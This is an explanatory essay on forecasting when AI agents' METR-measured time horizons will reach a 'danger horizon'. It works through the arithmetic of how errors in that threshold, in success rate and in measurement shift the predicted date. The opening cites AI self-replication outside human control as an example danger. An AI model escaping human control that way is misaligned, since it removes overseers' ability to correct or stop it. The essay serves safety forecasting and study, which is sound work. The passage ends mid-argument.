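# How much an error in the danger horizon moves the predicted date of dangerous AI autonomy

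## Time horizons, danger horizons and crossing dates

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can do a job of many steps without a person directing each one. The more an agent can do alone, the more harm it could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of self-replication outside human control and the development of chemical or biological weapons. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. It introduced a way to measure agents by the length of task they can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019. If autonomy becomes dangerous at some task length, extending the trend to that length gives a predicted date for the danger.

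Forecasting the date of dangerous AI autonomy requires the task length that agents can manage today, the rate at which it is growing, and the length at which agents become dangerous, called the danger horizon. METR can measure the first two, with some error, but no experiment has located the danger horizon, and a guess about it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. How far an error that large would move the predicted date depends on what METR's measure means and on how exponential growth converts multiples of task length into months.

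### From timed tasks to a time horizon

An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The success rate is 50% unless stated otherwise.

Kwa and colleagues assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, and timed skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they attempted most of them. The attempts, more than 800 in all, took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human attempts.

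The shortest tasks take seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data files from one format to another, and write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics processor code for a program that tests trading strategies on past data, with the goal of making it thirty times faster.

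AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off with task length. The fit finds the h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

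The curve slopes gently. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Taking five as the factor, an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of twelve-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. An agent can therefore complete some tasks well beyond its horizon and fail many just below it. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

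The hours in a 40-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task, not the time an agent can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor, with little or no background on the project, could do in two hours. The tasks are also self-contained and scored automatically, which makes them tidier than most work. On research tasks of two to four hours inside OpenAI, the company's *Research acceleration* puts agents' estimated success at only 46% in October 2026.

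Horizon estimates for individual models are rough. One of the paper's main authors says in a later note for METR that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the strongest models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With errors this large, a score 20% above the previous best means little. The errors affect the trend across many models less, because it spans horizons from seconds to hours.

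### Doublings and logarithms

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor over every equal period of time. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. For time horizons, this is the number of months it takes the frontier horizon, meaning the time horizon of the most capable models, to double.

Suppose the horizon is one hour today and the doubling time is four months. In four months the horizon is 2 hours, in eight months 4 hours, and in a year 8 hours. After two years, which is six doublings, it is 64 hours. Growth that merely added an hour every four months would have reached 7. In general:

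horizon after m months = horizon now × 2^(m/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. The formula also covers the time between doublings. After six months, one and a half doublings, the one-hour horizon has become 2^1.5, or about 2.8 hours.

To forecast a date, we do this calculation in reverse, starting with the target length and finding the number of doublings needed to reach it. For this we use the base-2 logarithm, written log₂, which is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to a given number.

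| Number | Base-2 logarithm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | one doubling |
| 4 | 2 | 2 × 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 × 2 × 2 |
| 10 | about 3.3 | between 8 and 16 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 |
| ½ | −1 | one doubling in the past |

On a calculator without a log₂ key, divide the ordinary base-10 logarithm by 0.301.

The number of doublings between two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one. Going from 1 hour to 8 takes three doublings, and so does going from 100 hours to 800, although the second increase is a hundred times as many hours. For the same reason, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the horizon by the same number.

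Using METR's data, Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at 2 seconds, and that of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or about 11.7 doublings (log₂ 3,300). The models are roughly six years apart, so the horizon doubled about every six months. This estimate uses only these two models, and o3 is above the long-run trend, so a line fitted through all the models should show somewhat slower growth.

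Kwa and colleagues got the seven-month doubling time by fitting a line to frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. Their estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The four-month doubling time comes from newer models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes the trend as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans has little effect on the estimated doubling time of AI time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The choice of which years to fit matters far more, because it can change the doubling time from seven months to four.

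### The danger horizon

The *danger horizon* is the time horizon at which AI autonomy becomes dangerous. Its true value is unknown and there is no agreed estimate, so a forecaster has to assume a value. The *crossing date* is the date on which the frontier time horizon will reach that assumed value if the trend holds.

The lack of agreement is understandable, because "dangerous" covers very different acts. Writing malicious software and running a covert laboratory need not become feasible at the same horizon. Agents' abilities also vary widely between tasks. The METR author's note reports horizons 40 to 100 times lower on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than on software and research tasks. A danger that depends on a weak skill might therefore not arrive until the software horizon is already very long.

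The most readily available figure for the danger horizon is one month of work. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to 167 hours, which is about how long a person works in a month (a calendar month has about 730 hours in total).

The first reason comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who in 2023 proposed classifying AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. He argued that a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the task would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. The second reason is that an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up the background of a job as a new employee does, and would then no longer need tasks that come with everything explained. New employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about a month.

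Both arguments concern the point at which an AI system becomes broadly useful, rather than danger as such. Kwa and colleagues are cautious in inferring harm from usefulness. They write that they "cannot rule out" that a system capable of one-month tasks could be transformative, potentially with the ability to cause catastrophic harm. They also point out that they extrapolate a one-month horizon only on software tasks, which is a weaker condition than the one-month lead across tasks in general that Ngo describes. The work month is therefore a sensible marker, but there is no special reason to think it is the true danger horizon.

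Other markers are about as easy to defend. Someone who thinks one competent, self-contained project is enough to do serious damage might choose a work week, 40 hours. Someone who thinks real danger takes a long campaign, with setbacks and changes of plan, might choose a work year, about 2,000 hours. But it is less clear what a work-year horizon means, because most projects that take people months involve other people, while METR's original tasks are all self-contained. The author's note raises the question of whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace a worker who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none. Results on these tasks can't answer that question, because none of the tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

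A danger horizon of a year is about 50 times as long as one of a week, so a tenfold error is well within the range of reasonable opinion.

### Where the frontier stands

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the best models. In May, METR added a warning to its measurements page that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new evidence from METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

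METR's update to its time horizon plot adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks is therefore a poor guide to a danger that would require a lot of judgment, though a better guide to one that consists mainly of coding.

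In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, an organisation concerned with AI safety. Todd puts the time horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. He inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal index of model capability and the past relationship between such indices and time horizons, without timing anyone on 40-hour tasks.

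Naam gives no success rate for the estimate of 30 to 40 hours, but it looks like a 50% figure. Elsewhere in the essay, the horizon inferred from a capability index at 80% success is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of 16 minutes, or about nine hours. 50% horizons have been four to six times as long as 80% horizons. Naam thinks all such numbers greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

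A round number is enough for worked examples. The standard example here sets the frontier time horizon at 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and the danger horizon at 167 hours. Forty hours is the top of Todd's range and also a work week, while 167 hours is METR's work month. If the danger horizon were a work week instead, the crossing date would already have arrived on these numbers.

If the assumed danger horizon of 167 hours is ten times too high, the true value is 16.7 hours, about two working days, and the frontier, at 40 hours, has already passed it. If it is ten times too low, the true value is 1,670 hours, or ten months of work. If 167 hours is correct, the frontier has to double slightly more than twice to reach it, from 40 hours to 80, then to 160 and a little beyond.

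## Calculating the crossing date and the effect of a tenfold error

Rearranging the growth formula gives the number of months until the crossing date.

### The crossing-date formula

Let H be the frontier time horizon today, D the danger horizon, d the doubling time in months, and m the number of months until the crossing date. On the crossing date the frontier horizon equals the danger horizon, so

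H × 2^(m/d) = D

Dividing both sides by H leaves the growth that is still needed, as a multiple of today's horizon:

2^(m/d) = D / H

Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides brings the exponent down:

m/d = log₂(D / H)

This is the number of doublings remaining. Each doubling takes d months, so multiplying by d gives the answer:

**months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(danger horizon / current horizon)**

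The two horizons can be in minutes, hours or work months, as long as both use the same unit. The answer is in the same unit as the doubling time.

Kwa and colleagues calculate when frontier models will reach a time horizon of one work month, or 10,020 minutes, starting from OpenAI's o1, which has a time horizon of 39 minutes. The horizon must grow by a factor of 257, which requires about eight doublings (log₂ 257 ≈ 8). With a doubling time of 218 days, eight doublings take 1,744 days, or 4.8 years from o1's release. This matches the paper's figure.

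### The standard example

In the standard example, the danger horizon of 167 hours is 4.175 times the current horizon of 40 hours, and log₂ 4.175 is 2.06.

At a four-month doubling time, 2.06 doublings take 8.2 months. Counting from 20 November 2026, that puts the crossing date in late July 2027. At a seven-month doubling time, the same number of doublings takes 14.4 months, which moves the crossing date to early February 2028.

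The table repeats the calculation for danger horizons ten times shorter and ten times longer.

| Danger horizon | Doublings remaining | Crossing date, doubling every 4 months | Crossing date, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7 hours | −1.26 | June 2026 (5.0 months ago) | late February 2026 (8.8 months ago) |
| 167 hours | 2.06 | late July 2027 (in 8.2 months) | early February 2028 (in 14.4 months) |
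| 1,670 hours | 5.38 | September 2028 (in 21.5 months) | January 2030 (in 37.7 months) |

A negative number of doublings means the crossing date is in the past. If the true danger horizon is 16.7 hours, it is already too late to prepare before the crossing.

The decimals let readers follow the arithmetic, but a starting value as rough as 40 hours can't support a forecast to the nearest week.

### What a tenfold error adds

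The dates in each column are evenly spaced, about 13.3 months apart at the faster doubling time and 23.3 months apart at the slower one. This even spacing is not specific to the numbers in the example.

Suppose the true danger horizon is k times the assumed one. The frontier then has to reach k × D instead of D. It can do this in two stages, by growing from H to D and then from D to k × D. The first stage takes as long as it did in the original forecast. The second stage is growth by a factor of k, which takes log₂ k doublings. In symbols:

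d × log₂(k × D / H) = d × log₂(D / H) + d × log₂ k

The extra time is therefore

**shift in months = doubling time × log₂ k**

For a given k, the shift does not depend on the current horizon or the assumed danger horizon. A forecaster who started from o1's 39 minutes and assumed a danger horizon of one work week would add the same number of months for a tenfold error as someone using the standard example. If the true danger horizon is shorter than the assumed one, k is less than 1 and its logarithm is negative, so the crossing date moves earlier. A tenfold error in this direction moves the date by the same number of months.

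| Size of error | Doublings | Shift, doubling every 4 months | Shift, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.00 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 3 times | 1.58 | 6.3 months | 11.1 months |
| 10 times | 3.32 | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |
| 100 times | 6.64 | 26.6 months | 46.5 months |
| 1,000 times | 9.97 | 39.9 months | 69.8 months |

Each further factor of ten in the table adds 3.32 doublings, so a thousandfold error moves the crossing date only three times as far as a tenfold one. The factor of 50 between a work week and a work year equals 5.64 doublings, which separates the two crossing dates by 22.6 months at the faster doubling time and 39.5 months at the slower.

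Moving the predicted date by one year would require the danger horizon to be wrong by a factor of 8 if the doubling time is four months, or 3.3 if it is seven months. Moving it by ten years would require an error of a factor of about a billion at four months, or about 145,000 at seven. Nobody's uncertainty about the danger horizon is that large, so someone who expects dangerous autonomy to arrive a decade later than the formula predicts must think that growth will slow down.

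### Errors in the current horizon

The formula uses the two horizons only as a ratio, the danger horizon divided by the current horizon. Halving the current horizon therefore has the same effect as doubling the danger horizon, since either change doubles the ratio and adds one doubling time to the wait. The crossing comes later than predicted if the danger horizon is higher than the forecaster assumed, and sooner if the current horizon is higher.

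Starting from 30 hours, the bottom of Benjamin Todd's range, instead of 40 hours raises the ratio by a third. This delays the crossing by 1.7 months if the doubling time is four months, or by 2.9 months if it is seven. A tenfold error in the danger horizon has a much larger effect.

Measured horizons can be further off than that. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) reported that the upper confidence bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its central estimate on the old set of tasks and 2.3 times on the new one. At a four-month doubling time, a model at the old upper bound would be 8.6 months further along the trend than its central estimate suggested, and a model at the new bound would be 4.8 months further along. METR had to work hard to add longer tasks to its suite, and the resulting improvement reduced the possible error in the date by less than four months.

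If the true danger horizon is ten times longer than assumed and the true current horizon is ten times shorter, the ratio between them is 100 times larger and the crossing date is 26.6 or 46.5 months later. If both horizons are ten times longer than assumed, the ratio and the date don't change.

All this assumes that a given ratio always represents the same amount of progress, so that going from 4 hours to 40 is as big a step for AI developers as going from 40 hours to 400. There is some evidence against this from shorter tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of the curve, and found that it is close to a straight line over most of the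 range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This is somewhat reassuring for the standard example, because the flat stretch is far below 40 hours, and above it Fithian's curve is nearly straight, as the formula requires. But the data quickly become sparse for longer tasks. According to METR, the Time Horizon 1.1 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. The lengths of the others are estimates. Nobody has the data to tell whether the curve stays nearly straight between 167 and 1,670 hours. A tenfold error there would amount to less than 3.32 doublings' worth of progress if the curve has another flat stretch, and more if it gets steeper.

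### METR's version of the argument

METR made the same argument when it first announced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The post claims that forecasts of arrival dates are fairly robust even to large measurement errors. If the absolute measurements are off by a factor of ten, it says, "that only changes the arrival time by around 2 years."

The formula gives a result consistent with METR's. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a tenfold error moves the crossing date by 23.3 months. With the more exact doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated, the shift is 688 days, or 1.9 years. METR was writing about errors in measured horizons, while the danger horizon is assumed, but the result still applies because the shift depends only on the factor by which the horizon is wrong.

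The two-year figure depends on the doubling time. In the same post, METR said it was confident only that the trend was between one and four doublings a year. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years at one doubling a year and by ten months at four. With the four-month doubling time that fits more recent models, METR's "around 2 years" becomes a little over one year.

Kwa and colleagues make a weaker claim in the paper itself. They write that even if the measurements are off by a factor of ten, the trend predicts that in under a decade agents will be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take humans days or weeks. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to a work month takes 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each. If o3's true horizon was only 11 minutes, it takes 5.6 years, which is still well under a decade.

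The word "only" in METR's sentence is more open to question than the number. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that a one-month horizon would arrive in mid-2029, a little over four years away at the time. Their 80% interval was about two years wide and covered noise in the data but not changes in the trend. A tenfold error would have moved the date by about the width of that interval, lengthening the wait by a little under half.

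In the standard example the crossing is much closer, so the same error matters more in proportion. It makes the wait 2.6 times as long, turning 8.2 months into 21.5 or 14.4 into 37.7, depending on the doubling time. The doubling time fixes the shift in months, so the shift stays the same size as the frontier approaches the assumed danger horizon and the remaining time shrinks. An error of two years either way was tolerable for someone deciding in 2025 whether dangerous autonomy was a problem for this decade or a later one, but in November 2026 a shift of thirteen months largely determines whether safeguards have to be ready by summer 2027.

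### Comparison with linear growth

The shift is small only because growth is exponential. For comparison, suppose the frontier horizon instead grew by a constant 10 hours a month, which is the average rate for a horizon that doubles from 40 hours to 80 in four months.

With linear growth, the frontier takes about 13 months to gain the 127 hours it needs to reach 167, and 163 months to gain the 1,630 hours it needs to reach 1,670. A tenfold error therefore moves the crossing date from December 2027 to June 2040, a shift of 150 months, compared with 13 months under exponential growth.

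With linear growth, the size of the shift would also depend on the assumed danger horizon, so a tenfold error would no longer move the predicted date by a fixed number of months. If the forecaster assumed a danger horizon of 16.7 hours and the true one were 167 hours, the crossing date would be only 15 months later than predicted.

Exponential growth keeps the shift small because the monthly gains grow along with the horizon. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier horizon gains less than 8 hours in the first month after 20 November 2026, but 266 hours in the month before it reaches 1,670 hours. It takes the same time to grow from 167 to 1,670 hours as from 16.7 to 167, because the increase is ten times as large and the growth is ten times as fast.

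In his talk *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, the physicist Albert Bartlett explained the same effect with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The fourth square gets eight grains, one more than the first three squares combined. Each doubling adds more than all the growth before it. When the frontier horizon doubles from 835 hours to 1,670, it likewise gains as much as in its entire history until then.

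Bartlett's best-known illustration comes from *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), which is about fossil fuel consumption. Bacteria in a bottle double in number every minute. There is one bacterium at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. It is therefore only 3% full at 11:55 and half full at 11:59. In the story, some bacteria start looking for more space at 11:58, when the bottle is a quarter full. A minute later they find three empty bottles, which quadruples their total space.

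The discovery gives them two more minutes. At noon the first bottle is full, at 12:01 two bottles are full, and at 12:02 all four are. The shift formula gives the same answer, since the doubling time is one minute and log₂ 4 is 2. If they had found nine new bottles, for a total of ten, they would have gained 3.3 minutes.

The arithmetic of reaching the limit is the same for bacteria in a bottle and for AI horizons, although a full bottle physically stops the bacteria from multiplying, whereas AI horizons could continue to grow past the danger horizon. In both cases, the importance of a delay depends on how much time is left. The new bottles gave the bacteria two extra minutes, which is very little compared with the hour they took to fill the first bottle, but at 11:59 it increased their remaining time from one minute to three.

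Bartlett gave a real example of the same mistake from Boulder, Colorado, where someone wrote to a newspaper that population growth was no problem because the valley had 15 times as much open space as developed land. One sixteenth of the valley's land was in use, which on the bacteria's clock is four minutes before noon.

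## Which errors the arithmetic absorbs

A tenfold error in the danger horizon shifts the predicted date by a fixed number of months because it doesn't change the growth rate. Errors in the measured horizons also shift the date by a fixed amount if they are *constant-factor errors*, which multiply every horizon by the same number and leave the doubling time unchanged. An error that is larger for newer models than for older ones also distorts the doubling time, so the shift in the predicted date grows with the length of the forecast.

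### The constant-factor test

Suppose three models, released four months apart, have true horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours. If a measurement flaw inflates every horizon to five times its true length, the recorded horizons are 50, 100 and 200 hours, which still double every four months. On a logarithmic chart, the flaw raises the whole line by 2.3 doublings without changing its slope. A forecast based on the chart therefore has the line crossing the danger horizon 9.3 months too early, whatever value the danger horizon has.

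Now suppose the flaw gets worse as horizons get longer, so that the recorded horizons are 10, 40 and 160 hours. The doubling time then appears to be two months instead of four. In a forecast based on these horizons, a danger one year away appears to be less than six months away, and a danger ten years away appears to be less than five years away.

One formula covers both cases:

recorded horizon = c × (true horizon)^a

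The recorded doubling time is the true one divided by a. In the first case, c is 5 and a is 1, and in the second, a is 2. The arithmetic absorbs an error in c, leaving only a fixed shift, but it can't absorb an error in a.

A constant-factor error in the measurements does not change the predicted date if the forecaster states the danger horizon in hours with the same error, because the ratio of the danger horizon to the measured horizon is still correct. A correction is needed only when the danger horizon refers to something other than what METR measures, such as a higher success rate or a different kind of work.

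### Errors with a known size

The table gives the main differences of this kind and how far each could move the crossing date.

| Source of error | Factor | Doublings | Shift, doubling every 4 months | Shift, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars on a single model | about 2 either way | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 | 2.0 to 2.6 | 8 to 10 months | 14 to 18 months |
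| Task lengths timed on insiders instead of outside contractors | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 9 to 17 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software work | 40 to 100 | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 months | 37 to 47 months |
| 99% success instead of 50%, on the simplest model | 69 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |

The error bars on single models nearly pass the test, because the errors of different models are highly correlated. Tasks that take humans equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite that happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI makes every model's horizon too long. This is why Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in the horizon of any one model. Conventions about human times also affect all models alike. According to a note by a METR paper co-author, using the arithmetic mean of human times instead of the geometric mean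 would make tasks about 25% longer. That would shift the predicted date by 1.3 months at a four-month doubling time and by 2.3 months at a seven-month one.

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the note's author, has pointed out an exception. For most of the longer tasks, human completion times are estimated rather than measured. If those estimates are systematically too long, they make recent models look more capable than they are but barely affect the results for older models, which can't do long tasks. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 would then not be real. This would be an error in *a*, and the available data cannot rule it out.

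**Success rate.** The gap between 50% and 80% success passes the test. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, and the difference is far smaller than the margin of error. A forecaster who thinks agents become dangerous only when they succeed 80% of the time can therefore keep the doubling time and add the months in the table. The ratio between the two horizons is less certain than the similar doubling times suggest, because METR estimates both horizons from one fitted curve, and better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

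The correction can also go the other way, because someone attacking computer systems may be able to try many times and need only one success in five. On METR's S-shaped curve, the 20% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor that the 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon. If that factor is five, a frontier model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 20% horizon of 200 hours, already beyond the assumed danger horizon of 167 hours.

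**The humans METR timed.** METR had outside contractors fix a small set of issues from its own codebase, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. A month's work by an experienced insider could therefore equal 835 to 3,000 hours on METR's scale. At a four-month doubling time, this would move the crossing date in the standard example from late July 2027 to between May and December 2028.

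This factor may not be constant across task lengths. Suppose an outsider needs an extra hour to learn how a program works. A job that takes an insider ten minutes would take the outsider 70 minutes, or seven times as long, but a ten-hour job would take 11 hours, or 10% longer. If much of the gap between insiders and outsiders comes from learning the background, the ratio should shrink on long projects, and a correction factor of 5 to 18 would be too large for a danger horizon of a month.

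Kwa and colleagues found signs of this problem when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The task lengths there are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the codebase. Compared with the times of METR's contractors, these estimates are too short mainly for the easiest tasks, which makes the horizons of weaker models too short and the growth too steep. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. A forecaster could absorb the error if it were the same for every task, but here it contributed to roughly halving the doubling time.

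**Kind of work.** Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software. Horizons in visual computer use are much shorter, partly because agents perceive the screen poorly. The METR author puts the coffee-making horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet at only about two minutes. The months in the table apply if the weaker skill improves as fast as the stronger one. With a 100-fold gap, a 40-hour software horizon corresponds to 24 minutes of computer use, and getting from there to 167 hours takes 8.7 doublings. That is under three years at a four-month doubling time, but nearly nine years at one doubling a year.

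For some kinds of work there may be no factor to apply. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software task in its SWE-Lancer benchmark did not correlate with whether models succeeded, though price should be a decent guide to the hours involved. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, an agent has no meaningful time horizon on those tasks.

### Very high reliability

Some dangerous acts leave no room for failure, so a forecaster might want the horizon at 99% success. METR can't measure it. According to an estimate in the author's note, measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero. A forecaster can get a figure only by assuming a shape for the success curve and extending it.

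Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed the simplest shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, measured in human working time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one hour of work then has a 25% chance of completing two. Its 50% horizon, h, behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

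P(success on a task of length t) = ½^(t/h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ln p / ln ½

For 99% success the fraction is about 1/69, because an agent with a 99% chance of completing each of 69 equal stages has about an even chance of completing them all (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5).

In the standard example, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. The 99% horizon therefore reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which means it reaches 167 hours in August 2029 at the faster doubling time and August 2031 at the slower. Requiring 99.9% adds another 3.3 doublings, because each additional nine in the success rate makes the horizon ten times shorter. Horizons at different success rates share a doubling time in Ord's model because, if the hazard rate halves every seven months, the length of task an agent can complete at any given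 success rate doubles every seven months.

Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. Its extra parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and less than 1 if the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For humans k was about 0.37, so a human with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

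The change makes 99% horizons much shorter. On a Weibull curve the factor of 69 becomes 69^(1/k), which is about 1,200 when k is 0.6. The frontier's 99% horizon in the standard example drops from 35 minutes to two, and the gap widens from 6.1 doublings to 10.2, which would take 41 months at a four-month doubling time and 71 at seven. But METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that the 99% horizon on METR's curve is 20 times longer. Choosing between two curves that fit about equally well therefore changes the gap by 4.3 doublings, which is 17 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower.

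Even so, the error seems to be a constant factor. Hamilton found that k changed little as models improved. Almost all the progress came from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lowered the hazard rate throughout the task. If that continues, the 99% horizon will keep doubling as fast as the 50% horizon, although nobody knows how much shorter it is.

Ord's revised account of why agents fail is less well supported. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from a success curve whether the hazard rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard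 ones, or 41% overall, well above the 25% that a single constant hazard rate predicts. The hazard rate seems to fall in the second hour, although it stays the same within each task.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard changes during a task. In this example, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs of a one-hour task is 41%, the same as the chance of completing a two-hour task once. If two successes were more likely than completing the two-hour task, the hazard would have to rise during a task. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no model whose hazard clearly falls. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the hazard appeared to rise. In the newer release, that result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks on which humans were timed. Zhao's method assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes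 on for longer, which METR's data can't confirm.

The crossing date is most sensitive to how strongly success depends on the particular task. Zhao cites a reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs ended with the same result every time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which finds that the horizon for succeeding four times out of four is only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. That difference delays the crossing by five months at the faster doubling time and nine at the slower. If a dangerous task happens to suit an agent, the agent may become reliable at it years before the general 99% horizon reaches that task's length.

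### Combining several factors

Factors multiply, so their logarithms add. If the danger requires 80% success, a factor of 5, and the forecaster has an insider's month in mind, a factor of 10, the combined factor is 50, or 2.3 + 3.3 = 5.6 doublings. That moves the crossing date as far as changing the danger horizon from a work week to a work year would. Factors in opposite directions offset each other. If one success in five is enough to be dangerous, the 10 is divided by 5 instead of multiplied by it, which leaves a factor of 2.

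Known corrections add in full, but independent uncertainties partly cancel, because they are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction. They can be combined by adding in quadrature, which means expressing each in doublings and taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

For example, the current horizon might be uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, the reliability correction by a factor of 5 and the danger horizon by a factor of 10. In doublings these are 1, 2.3 and 3.3, and

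√(1² + 2.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.2

The combined uncertainty is 4.2 doublings either way, a factor of about 18, compared with the factor of 100 that multiplying the three factors would give. This amounts to 16.7 months if the doubling time is four months, or 29.2 months if it is seven.

Most of the 16.7-month uncertainty in the predicted date comes from the danger horizon. If METR could measure the current horizon perfectly, the total would fall only to 16.2 months. Narrowing the uncertainty in the danger horizon from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would reduce it to 11.9 months.

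Combining the three ranges in quadrature works only if they all have the same confidence level and their uncertainties are independent. A covert campaign, for instance, might need both a long horizon and very few mistakes. If the danger horizon and the reliability requirement tend to be high together, the true range is wider than the one calculated in quadrature.

### Naam's objection

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam accepts that exponential growth quickly overcomes constant factors, since even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings. But he objects that the gap between tests and real work is growing.

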